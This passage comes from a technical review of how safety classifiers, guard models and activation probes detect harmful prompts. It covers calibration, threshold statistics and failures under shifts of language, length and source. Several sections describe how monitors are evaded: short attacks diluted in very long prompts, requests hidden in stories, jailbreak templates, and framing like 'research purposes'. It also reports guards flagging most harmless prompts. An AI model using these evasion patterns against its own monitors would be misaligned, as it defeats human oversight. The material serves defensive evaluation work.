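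Rarity also changes what a calibrated score means. Developers often train and test classifiers on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. On such data, a calibrated score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that a text is harmful. If the same classifier is then used where there is one harmful text for every 9,999 harmless ones, the odds for that score become 19 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. The classifier still ranks texts equally well, but anyone who reads its score as a probability will greatly overestimate the risk.

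### Thresholds that missed their target

McKenzie and colleagues' figures show how much a classifier catches at exactly 1% false positives. In practice, the rate often misses its target. Guan and colleagues measured both error rates for their probes and text monitors on complete replies:

| Monitor | False positives when aiming for 1% | Recall | False positives when aiming for 5% | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
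| Mean probe | 3.9% | 89.6% | 19.0% | 98.6% |
| Last-token probe | 2.5% | 73.7% | 10.4% | 95.4% |
| Rolling probe | 6.8% | 92.8% | 12.2% | 96.2% |
| Attention probe | 3.9% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 96.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 92.8% | 6.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 2.1% | 95.1% | 5.6% | 96.8% |

With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, the rolling probe and the fine-tuned monitor had the same recall, but the probe flagged 33 of the 483 safe replies (6.8%) and the fine-tuned monitor flagged one. At the probe's rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 68,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 at the target rate.

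Guan and colleagues had only 51 safe replies for setting these thresholds. One false alarm among 51 is 2%, so meeting a 1% target requires a threshold above all 51 scores. Even that guarantees little about the false alarm rate on new replies, as the next part of the calculation shows.

### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Suppose a classifier's true false positive rate is p. The chance that it raises no false alarm on n independent harmless examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. When this chance falls below 5%, a developer who sees no false alarms can rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives

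n ≈ 3 / p

which statisticians call the rule of three. Bounding the false positive rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless examples without a single false alarm. If one example does raise an alarm, the developer needs about 4,700 in total.

| Harmless examples, none flagged | Upper bound on the false positive rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 51 | 5.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
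| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row corresponds to the harmless half of a balanced set of 32 labeled examples. Those 32 examples may be enough to find a useful direction in the activations, but the developer cannot use them to certify a threshold. Even the 17% bound would not hold if the developer had trained the probe on them, because a probe can fit its training examples perfectly whatever their labels are.

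The same bounds apply when a developer sets the threshold just above the highest score among n harmless examples. On average, 1/(n + 1) of new harmless texts will score above that threshold. With 51 examples this is 1.9%, close to Qwen3Guard's 2.1%. Chance could also explain most of the other failures to meet the 1% target, although the rolling probe's 6.8% exceeds the 5.7% bound.

Chance is a less convincing explanation at the 5% target, where all four probes had at least twice the intended rate. If the replies were independent draws from one source, 51 examples would lead less than 1% of the time to a rate as high as the mean probe's 19%. But some replies answered the same prompts, so the 51 carried less information than independent examples would, and the test cannot show that probes' thresholds are inherently less stable.

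Text monitors also missed their false-alarm targets when other models wrote the replies. With a 1% target, the fine-tuned monitor had a false-alarm rate of 3.3% on replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Qwen3Guard had a rate of 3.5%. A threshold can also be too high. On replies from Qwen3-4B, the rolling probe raised no false alarms at the 1% target but caught only 5.1% of the harmful replies.

### A threshold that kept one error rate and lost the other

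More examples of the same kind do not help if the classifier is used on different kinds of text. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained difference-of-averages probes on five language models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary harmless ones. Schwarz used another 100 of each to choose a layer and to set the threshold so that 95% of those harmful requests scored above it. On further requests from broad public collections, the probes' AUROCs were between 0.996 and 0.999.

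Schwarz then applied the same probes and thresholds to 70 pairs of requests. In each pair, one request was harmful and the other was for legitimate work on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. The probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, close to the target of 95%, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The thresholds had been set using the scores of harmful requests, and nothing in the procedure limited false alarms on harmless requests about dangerous subjects.

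Part of the failure was in the ranking, since AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. Even with thresholds refitted on other matched pairs, the two error rates averaged 23% to 33%. Other types of probe trained on the same data flagged fewer harmless requests, but at their own thresholds they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Schwarz also trained probes on matched pairs for three models, and these probes separated harmful from harmless requests, so those models' activations did contain the distinction.

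A good result on a standard benchmark would not have ruled this out. The same probes rarely flagged the harmless prompts in XSTest, a public benchmark, even though those prompts contain alarming words used innocently. XSTest has 250 such prompts, and Schwarz notes that even zero false alarms on them would leave the true rate uncertain. By the rule of three, the upper bound would be 1.2%, and it would apply only to prompts like those in XSTest.

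### Correcting the scores after training

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct overconfidence. The developer divides every raw score by a constant T before applying the sigmoid:

probability = sigmoid(z / T)

Dividing a raw score of 4 by a temperature of T = 2 lowers the resulting probability from 0.98 to 0.88. The developer chooses the T that minimises log loss on labelled examples. Fitting one number needs far fewer labels than fitting thousands of weights. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a single temperature reduced the label-only guard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%.

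However, a temperature fitted on one dataset may not suit another. Liu, Huang and colleagues fitted one for each guard on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. Llama Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and MD-Judge's average ECE on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it cannot improve AUROC or recall at a 1% false positive rate. A well-fitted temperature makes the scores better probabilities, which helps a developer who wants to send uncertain cases to a reviewer, but it does not make a threshold chosen on one dataset work on another.

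Developers can also improve a guard's calibration during training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training for stable verdicts across wordings cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on BeaverTails, though the average ECE across all the guards was still 0.29 after training. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a training method that presents the same case in several formats. If a guard is 98% confident in one format but gives the correct label an average probability of only 70% in the others, training pushes its confidence towards 70%. The method penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, because a reviewer can still catch a case that the guard marks as uncertain.

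Other corrections use unlabelled texts. Batch calibration averages a guard's probabilities over a batch, divides each new probability by the average for its class, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This assumes that the average reflects the guard's bias and not the mix of texts. In ordinary traffic, nearly everything is harmless, and a guard might correctly give "unsafe" an average probability of 2%. Batch calibration would then raise a typical text's probability of being unsafe from 2% to 50%. Liu, Huang and colleagues saw the same problem on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts. Batch calibration raised WildGuard's ECE there from 4.4% to 25.2%.

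Unlabelled traffic is more useful for setting the threshold directly. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 contains 0.3 harmful ones on average. A developer can score all 3,000, read the few with the highest scores, remove any that are harmful, and set the threshold just above the rest. This gives the 0.1% bound without anyone labelling all 3,000 conversations, and the developer can repeat it whenever the traffic or the guarded model changes.

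The method works only while harm is rare. If 1% of traffic were harmful and the developer flagged the top 0.1% of scores, the classifier could catch at most a tenth of the harmful traffic. The method also doesn't measure recall, which requires labelled harmful examples. With 100 of them, an estimated recall of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a classifier that catches 43% from one that catches 55%.

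## Changes of language, length and source

Traffic changes even when nobody is trying to get past a classifier. A service gains users who write in another language, or its customers start pasting whole codebases into their prompts. The classifier then has to score a different kind of text from the examples labeled earlier.

Tillman and Mossing trained harassment and violence probes on GPT-4o using English passages and tested them on passages in other languages. They also trained probes on single messages and tested them on conversations with several turns. They varied the size of the training set and plotted AUROC on the new kind of text against AUROC on the kind used in training, so that readers can compare probes that do equally well on the latter. If two probes both reach 0.90 on English, but one scores 0.88 on other languages and the other 0.83, the second relies more on something specific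 to English.

Two categories and two changes gave four comparisons. At a given AUROC on familiar text, prompted probes matched or beat plain probes in all four, while sparse-autoencoder probes did worse than plain probes in two. The methods differed most when the language changed. Some probes scored higher on the unfamiliar text, which can happen because the two sets of test passages aren't equally hard. The results are also rough, because splitting the 522-passage test set leaves small groups. All languages other than English form a single group, so a probe could do well on French and badly on Thai, and the average wouldn't show it.

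### A short attack in a very long prompt

A change in length can cause a far larger failure. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts about a million tokens at once. They trained the probes on short attacks, ordinary short traffic, harmless questions about cybersecurity, and synthetic conversations with and without attacks. They left out long prompts because the activations for so many tokens overflow the memory of the training hardware. Training one probe on long prompts for comparison took 22 times the resources.

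The researchers set each probe's threshold on a separate collection of short prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. To make long test prompts, they surrounded short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

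A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of the long attacks. Some invented scores show why. As in the earlier pooling example, give each harmful token a raw score of 4 and each ordinary token −1, with an alarm above 0. A prompt with 50 tokens of each kind has an average score of

(50 × 4 − 50 × 1) / 100 = 1.5

and the probe flags it. With the same 50 harmful tokens in a prompt of 900,000, the average is

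(50 × 4 − 899,950 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.9997

A completely harmless prompt would score −1, so the attack has almost no effect on the result. The average would reach 0 only if a fifth of the prompt, or 180,000 tokens, were harmful.

Attention pooling can give the harmful tokens more weight, but in this example each one would need about 4,500 times the weight of an ordinary token. A probe trained on short prompts would not have needed such an extreme ratio during training.

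Taking the highest token score solves the dilution problem, since the maximum is 4 however long the prompt is. But every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens sets off an alarm 0.01% of the time, while a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens sets one off 59% of the time (1 − e^(−0.9)).

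Averaging scores over short windows and then taking the highest average is a compromise. If one stray token scores 4 and the nine ordinary tokens in its window score −1 each, the window average is (4 − 9) / 10 = −0.5, which causes no alarm. Ten harmful tokens in a row that score 4 each still average 4.

The measured results follow the same pattern. All the probes in the table except the two linear ones first pass each token's activation through a small neural network. MultiMax is DeepMind's name for a probe that scores every token in several learned ways, takes the highest score under each way of scoring, and adds these up.

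| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to maxima after training | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 scores per token | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe, maximum over 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
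| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The moving average in the second row gives the newest token half the weight, so a single stray token can shift it considerably. In the invented example, one score of 4 would raise the average from −1 to 1.5. The selected probe takes an attention-weighted average within each window, so a token with a large enough weight can still dominate. In practice, though, the probe flagged few harmless prompts.

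The selected probe's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash is less certain than their miss rates of 3% and 6% suggest. These rates fit a test set of 231 attacks, of which the probe missed 7 and Flash missed 14. The probe also flagged slightly more harmless prompts, and Kramár and colleagues picked it after comparing results on the test data. The difference between 3% and 99% is far too large for these factors to explain. Better pooling gave nearly the same result on long prompts as training on long prompts.

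Prompted judges can also fail on long inputs. Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. Flash and Pro missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones, although the two test sets contain different requests.

Dilution also occurs in texts much shorter than a million tokens. Zhang and colleagues inserted passages with personal information into documents and cut each document to 2,048 tokens. A small neural network applied to the average activation classified 72 of 100 test documents correctly, while a MultiMax probe classified all 100 correctly. The inserted passages came from a different collection than the documents around them, so the MultiMax probe may have relied partly on the change in style.

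### Long conversations and harmless questions about hacking

Kramár and colleagues also tested synthetic conversations that begin harmlessly and turn into requests for an attack. Their hard negatives were similar conversations that stay harmless, along with short questions such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exploited a software flaw. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks and the short hard negatives.

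| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Short hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 11.4% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 10.1% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 4.7% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 6.7% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 14.1% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
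| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 6.7% | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 25.5% | 27.4% | 14.8% |

On short prompts, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of attacks, but the probe flagged less than half as many hard negatives. Much of this difference is probably due to labels. The probe's training data included hard negatives, which show where experts draw the line between studying an attack and carrying one out, while Gemini had only written instructions. Eight other judge prompts did not significantly improve Gemini's results.

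In conversations, Flash caught more attacks than the selected probe but also raised more false alarms. Only two probes in the study missed fewer multi-turn attacks than Flash, and both flagged more than 70% of the harmless conversations. The probes were trained on synthetic conversations, so a lack of conversations in training doesn't explain their misses. The false-alarm rates are rough because they are consistent with a set of 61 harmless conversations, of which Flash flagged 12 and the selected probe flagged 7.

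### Text from another collection

A change of source can reverse the ranking of two probes even when the task stays the same. Zhang and colleagues also tested their Nemotron Safety Guard probes for Qwen3.5-9B on WildGuardMix, without retraining them. MultiMax, the most accurate on Nemotron, fell from 80.5% to 69.0%. A two-layer network on the last token's activation fell from 74.1% to 69.0%, while the probe that reuses the model's drafting layer went from 78.2% to 79.0%. A developer who had compared the probes only on Nemotron would therefore have chosen MultiMax, which lost 11.5 points on WildGuardMix. These results cover only one model and one pair of datasets, and accuracy doesn't show whether a probe ranks examples poorly or has a badly placed threshold.

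Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect of source using 18 datasets with a total of 105,000 texts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary questions, emails, and prompt injections hidden in documents. Fomin trained linear probes on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The usual method, five-fold cross-validation, mixes texts from every dataset into both training and test data. On Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, and leaving out whole datasets gave 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

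Some of that drop may come from the calculation. Each left-out dataset gets its scores from a different probe, and the reported AUROC pools all of those scores as if they were on one scale. If one probe scores everything higher than another, the pooled AUROC can fall even when each probe ranks its own texts well. Accuracy on individual datasets avoids the pooling but still depends on the threshold, which was 0.5. On one mixed dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other texts from that dataset and 69.1% when it had not. On another, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%.

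Six of the datasets contain only malicious texts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can label these texts correctly just by recognising their source. A separate classifier identified a text's dataset from its activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven ways to reduce the probes' dependence on the source, including removing the directions in the activations that best identified it. Overall accuracy on left-out datasets changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. This shortcut may not be the whole explanation, though. Deleting 14 suspicious features from a sparse-autoencoder probe hardly changed its AUROC, perhaps because other features carry the same information.

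Adding a question to the prompt helps somewhat on new sources. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) left out one dataset at a time and compared several kinds of text added after the user's prompt. One was an instruction to begin the reply by classifying the input as "malicious" or "benign", and another had the same format but used the meaningless classes "A" and "B". The probe used the activation at the end of the added text, before the model wrote its reply. The table shows the average change in AUROC over nine datasets, compared with adding nothing.

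| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.001 | +0.001 | +0.013 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.004 | +0.008 | +0.006 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +0.036 | +0.012 | +0.027 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +0.038 | +0.006 | +0.032 |

Asking for a classification seems to matter more than naming the thing to be classified. That complicates Tillman and Mossing's suggestion that a question works by making the model gather information about the category it names. Naming the real classes did improve recall at 1% false positives, but that evidence comes from a single noisy threshold. Asking for a classification doesn't always help, either. On Llama, an instruction to classify prompts by length lowered AUROC by 0.016.

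### Words and phrasing that stand in for harm

A drop in performance on new data doesn't show what a probe has learned. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by changing a text's meaning while keeping its form. They trained small classifiers on the last token's activation in the final layer of several models, using one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread".

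On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on harmful AdvBench requests and harmless Alpaca instructions still flagged 79% of the harmless rewrites. After GPT-4o paraphrased those rewrites, the probe flagged only 4%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 74% and 0.2%. The probes had evidently learned a good deal about how AdvBench phrases its requests.

The probes often failed completely when the harmful texts came from a new collection. Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models, using one of two collections of harmful requests and again taking the harmless texts from Alpaca. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on unseen texts from the training sources, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other harmful collections. One possible reason is that one of the training collections consists of questions while Alpaca consists largely of instructions, so a probe trained on the two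 could treat an instruction as a sign of harmlessness.

These figures measure decisions at a fixed boundary. A probe that misses every harmful text at that boundary could still rank harmful texts above harmless ones. Wang and colleagues also found that naive Bayes on word counts scored almost as well as the probes on familiar data. That shows the test was easy, but the probes may still have classified the texts in a different way.

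Schwarz trained word-based classifiers on the same 200 requests as the probes. On broad public collections, these classifiers had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, not far below the probes'. On the 70 matched pairs, they fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than guessing. The probes scored 0.70 to 0.86 on those pairs, so they had learned something beyond vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues report that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of the alarming but harmless prompts in XSTest, while Schwarz's difference-of-averages probes flagged at most 1.2%. The two studies used different layers, pooling rules, training collections and thresholds. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so neither result is enough to conclude that probes in general react to trigger words.

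Probes trained on broader data did much better in Schwarz's tests. This set was fitted to about 3,000 requests, none from the matched pairs, in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. The best kind, which corrected for normal variation in activations, reached AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs. With thresholds from the same broad collection, this kind of probe and a similar one caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On three other sets of pairs, they flagged fewer legitimate requests, 5% to 14%, but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones. The improvement can't all be credited to the data, because the fitting method, layer and pooling rule changed too.

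McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 prompts by hand to mislead their high-stakes probe. Besides the false alarm over "emergency" exit doors, they found that the probe could miss high-stakes prompts. Prompts advocating "responsible money laundering" could get past it, and humour or a harmless opening sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request. One prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. In another, about a signal jammer, the word "jammer" scored as high-stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. The prompts are too few and too deliberately chosen to give an error rate.

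Some of these associations came from the training data. GPT-4o tended to describe low-stakes situations with words such as "minor", so a phrase like "minor wound" could lower the score of a serious situation. The word-count filter on the training texts didn't prevent this, because filtering single words doesn't remove every cue in examples written by a language model.

### Whether few labels make the problem worse

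A small training set contains more coincidences that a probe can learn. Suppose 10,000 features of wording have nothing to do with harm, and each appears in a random half of the texts. The chance that a given feature matches all n labels, or is the opposite of all of them, is 2/2ⁿ. With 8 labels, about 78 of the 10,000 features would do this. With 32 labels, almost certainly none would, but about 500 would still agree or disagree with the label in at least 22 of the 32 texts. With 1,000 labels, it is extremely unlikely that any feature would agree or disagree in such a large share of the texts.

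More labels remove coincidences of this kind, but not a cue built into the source. If every harmful text in a collection is a question and every harmless one is an instruction, sentence form matches the label just as well at 100,000 texts as at 32. Only adding harmless questions and harmful instructions would break the match. Fomin's probes were trained on tens of thousands of texts and still lost accuracy on new datasets.

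Testing the effect of few labels directly would mean training probes on, say, 32, 300 and 3,000 examples from one source, then testing each on texts where the surface cue and the correct label disagree. None of these studies does that. Tillman and Mossing vary the number of labels and test under a change of language, and McKenzie and colleagues plot performance on outside datasets against the amount of synthetic training data, but neither study controls which cues agree with the labels. Wang and colleagues and Schwarz do separate cues from labels, but don't vary the amount of training data.

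The closest evidence for very small training sets comes from Sadhu and colleagues. They took about ten labelled pairs from each of eleven collections, covering general safety, regulatory compliance and professional rules. They fitted a difference-of-averages probe on Llama-3.2-1B to all but one of the collections and tested it on the one left out. The probe and a word-based classifier both had an average AUROC of 0.728, while randomly chosen directions averaged 0.557.

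Despite the tie, the probe scored 0.783 on regulatory cases, against 0.523 for the word-based classifier, and 0.549 on legal questions, against 0.865. A few labels were therefore enough to find a direction that sometimes worked on a new source, but a developer couldn't have predicted where it would work. The probe also needed related training data. When Sadhu and colleagues left every safety collection or every compliance collection out of training, its AUROC on the missing family was close to 0.5.

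### Guards and judges take shortcuts too

In the compliance benchmark that Sadhu and colleagues used most, each example pairs a written rule with a scenario, and the classifier must predict whether the scenario breaks the rule. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.952 on familiar data, and 0.955 when they deleted the rule and refitted the probe. A probe direction learned from positive and negative film reviews averaged 0.914 on the same cases. Scenarios that break rules evidently sound negative, and a classifier can do well by detecting that.

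To block this shortcut, they built a benchmark of 200 sets, each with two rules and two scenarios. An invented set shows the design:

| | The company deletes the data after 400 days | The company deletes the data after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete data within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule: keep data for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each label, so neither predicts the label on its own. The probe's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.54, depending on the model. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.50 to 0.52, as expected, because they apply fixed categories of harm and weren't built to read a new rule. Latent Policy Guard, which reads the user's policy, scored 0.535. In the earlier test that swapped a violated rule for its permissive counterpart, this guard's verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases.

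A prompted judge with 8 billion weights did no better when it had to answer in a single token, with an AUROC of 0.507. When the same judge could reason step by step, its AUROC rose to 0.849, and it got all four cases right in about three quarters of the sets, compared with 6% for guessing. The reasoning test covered only 40 sets with one prompt, so the true share could be from 59% to 85%. The task is to compare numbers with a limit, which suits step-by-step reasoning, and the result may not carry over to vaguer rules about harassment or medical advice.

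Alarming words also cause guards to flag harmless prompts. Sadhu and colleagues report that WildGuard flagged 75% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. But a guard's broad training can help on a new source. In Fomin's comparison, Llama Guard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests with a false positive rate of 3.0%, while the linear probes, tested on datasets they hadn't trained on, caught 65% with a false positive rate of 3.7%. These requests may not have been new to Llama Guard, because public collections of harmful prompts are widely used to train guards.

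A judge has no labelled training examples to overfit, but the wording of its prompt can have a similar effect. Fomin tried four prompts for a Llama judge that had to find instructions hidden in emails and other documents. Recall ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. The prompt with the highest recall, which told the model to act as a security analyst, also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A developer who tested the prompts only on attacks would have missed this and thought it the best of the four.

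## Attack styles absent from the training data

A probe can learn to separate known attacks from harmless prompts with a few dozen examples, at least on easy datasets. But people who want harmful answers keep changing their prompts, so a developer needs to know whether the probe will also catch attacks that were unknown when it was trained. One reason to think it will is that the probe has learned a direction in the activations that corresponds to harm. A new attack still asks for something harmful, so it should move the activations in the same direction. The probe should then catch it too, and keep the advantage it gained from its first few labels.

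The weak point is the claim that new attacks share the direction probes learned from old ones. Researchers have tested this claim by measuring the directions and by counting how many unfamiliar attacks probes miss.

### What counts as a new attack

An attack can be new to a classifier in different ways, and each makes for a different test:

| Kind of attack | Where the test prompts come from | What the attacker knew |
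|---|---|---|
| Held-out | Researchers keep a known style of attack out of training and test on it | Nothing about any classifier |
| Collected against another system | People attack a different model or classifier, and researchers reuse their prompts | How the other system responded |
| Adapted to the classifier | An attacker revises prompts in response to this classifier's verdicts | How this classifier responded |

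Reused attacks can make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose people send 1,000 attacks to classifier A, which stops 950. Researchers then send the 50 that got through to classifier B, which stops 45. B misses 10% of this set and A misses 100%, but A's rate is 100% because the set contains only attacks that A missed. If the same people had attacked B instead, the set would contain only attacks that B missed.

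Attacks adapted to the classifier are the most demanding test, and Kramár and colleagues write that their probes do not significantly reduce the success rate of such attacks. The results below all come from held-out or reused attacks, so they show how classifiers handle unfamiliar attacks but not how they handle an attacker who adapts to them.

### How closely the directions have to match

A probe can catch an attack that moves the activations in a somewhat different direction from the one it learned. Suppose the new attack's activations lie Δ standard deviations away from harmless ones, and activations in both classes vary equally in every direction, following a bell curve. If the probe's direction is at an angle θ to the attack's, the probe registers only Δ × cos θ of that distance, and

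AUROC = Φ(Δ × cos θ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For an attack with Δ = 3, the results are:

| Cosine of the angle | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 0.98 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 8% |
| 0 (right angle) | 0.50 | 1% |

At a cosine of 0.5, the probe's AUROC is still fairly good, but its recall has fallen by nearly three quarters. A probe can therefore seem to transfer to a new attack when judged by AUROC, yet be of little use at the threshold a developer would choose.

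Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, compared activation directions for three automated methods that spread a harmful request over several turns. They ran the methods on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find each method's direction, they took the average activation at the end of the attacker's final message and subtracted the average for harmless conversations on matching topics.

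Each direction generally worked best on the attack method it came from. Two of the methods had fairly similar directions, while the third's was different, and transfer to or from the third was weaker. The cosines between methods were low to moderate, which still indicates some overlap, because two random directions in a 4,096-number activation typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. So the claim that new attacks share the old direction was partly right for these attacks, and how well it held depended on which attack the probe had learned from.

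Husieva and Alvarez build on work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who compared activations at two neighbouring points in a prompt. Activations at the last token of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, even when the model goes on to comply. Those at the marker that ends the user's turn cluster by whether the model will refuse. An attack can therefore defeat a model's refusal training without hiding the harm from a probe, if the probe learned to recognise harm rather than refusal.

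In the multi-turn attacks, harm became easier to detect as the conversation went on. The directions separated attacks from harmless conversations best when the model had the whole history, and less well when it had only the latest message. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the harmful aim may be more explicit in later messages. If so, harm would also become easier to detect for a judge reading the text.

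### Published jailbreaks and requests hidden in stories

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack classifiers on two kinds of attack absent from the probes' training data. For the first, they applied a list of published jailbreak techniques to the plain attacks in their test set. For the second, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a story around each plain attack, and used another model to check that the guarded model's reply was still harmful. Gemini wrote each story in a single attempt, with no feedback on whether it had succeeded, so the second test is closer to a held-out attack than to adaptive red teaming, the term they use for it.

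| Classifier | Plain attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed | Short hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 10.1% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Selected design, switched to maxima after training | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
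| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 6.7% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 25.5% |

The linear probe with mean pooling missed five times as many jailbreaks as plain attacks. The linear probe in the next row learned its weights in the same way but uses the highest moving average of the token scores, and it missed only 3% of jailbreaks. This suggests that the shared direction still gave high scores to part of the prompt when the harmful request was in a jailbreak, but averaging over the whole prompt diluted them.

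The likely cause is the dilution that made the same probe miss attacks in very long prompts. Take the earlier invented prompt with 50 harmful tokens scoring 4 and 50 ordinary tokens scoring −1, for an average of 1.5. If a jailbreak adds 200 more tokens that score −1 each, the average becomes

(50 × 4 − 250 × 1) / 300 ≈ −0.17

and the probe lets the prompt through. A moving average avoids this, but at a price. That version flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, so a developer could not use it alone.

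The selected probe missed fewer jailbreaks than plain attacks, even though jailbreaks are meant to make detection harder. It may respond to the strange instructions in a jailbreak rather than to the harmful request inside them. If so, it could raise many false alarms on a service that security researchers use, though this would matter little on one whose customers never write that way. Putting harmless questions in the same jailbreaks would test this explanation, but the study has no such prompts.

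Stories were much harder for the selected probe, which missed 42% of them, twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Part of that gap comes from the threshold, because Flash was more likely to label a doubtful prompt an attack. It flagged 14% of the short hard negatives, while the selected probe flagged 7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the same share of hard negatives as the selected probe and missed 34% of the stories, but it also missed more of the plain attacks and the jailbreaks. The version of the selected probe that switches to maxima came close to Flash on both stories and hard negatives. Their miss rates on stories differed by 2 points, which could easily be chance if the set contained 431 stories, a size consistent with the reported rates.

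On balance, the language models do better on stories, and the stronger probes do better on published jailbreaks. A story keeps little of the original wording, and a model that reads the whole text may be better at working out the story's purpose. This explanation is a guess, and Flash Lite, which also reads the whole text, did no better than the selected probe.

### Attacks that people wrote against other systems

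Anthropic has published two studies that test probes on attacks by human red-teamers, people paid or invited to break a system's defences. The earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), trained probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Claude models wrote about 70,000 training prompts, half of them harmful, following a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Many of the prompts had been transformed, for example by translation, a cipher or a jailbreak template.

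About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous questions altered with a mix of transformations, some used in the training data and some held out. Another 2,500 were prompts that red-teamers had used to get harmful responses from Claude 3.5 models protected by other classifiers.

To focus on low false positive rates, the researchers measured the area under the recall curve on a logarithmic scale. False positive rates between 0.1% and 1% then count as much as those between 1% and 10%. They compared three probes with separate classifiers that they had fine-tuned on the same kind of data from smaller models in the same family:

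- The **mean probe** averaged the activations over the prompt. It did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which costs 0.6% as much to run as the guarded model.
- The **moving-average probe** used the same training but took the highest moving average of the token scores. It did slightly better than a classifier about 2% of the guarded model's size.
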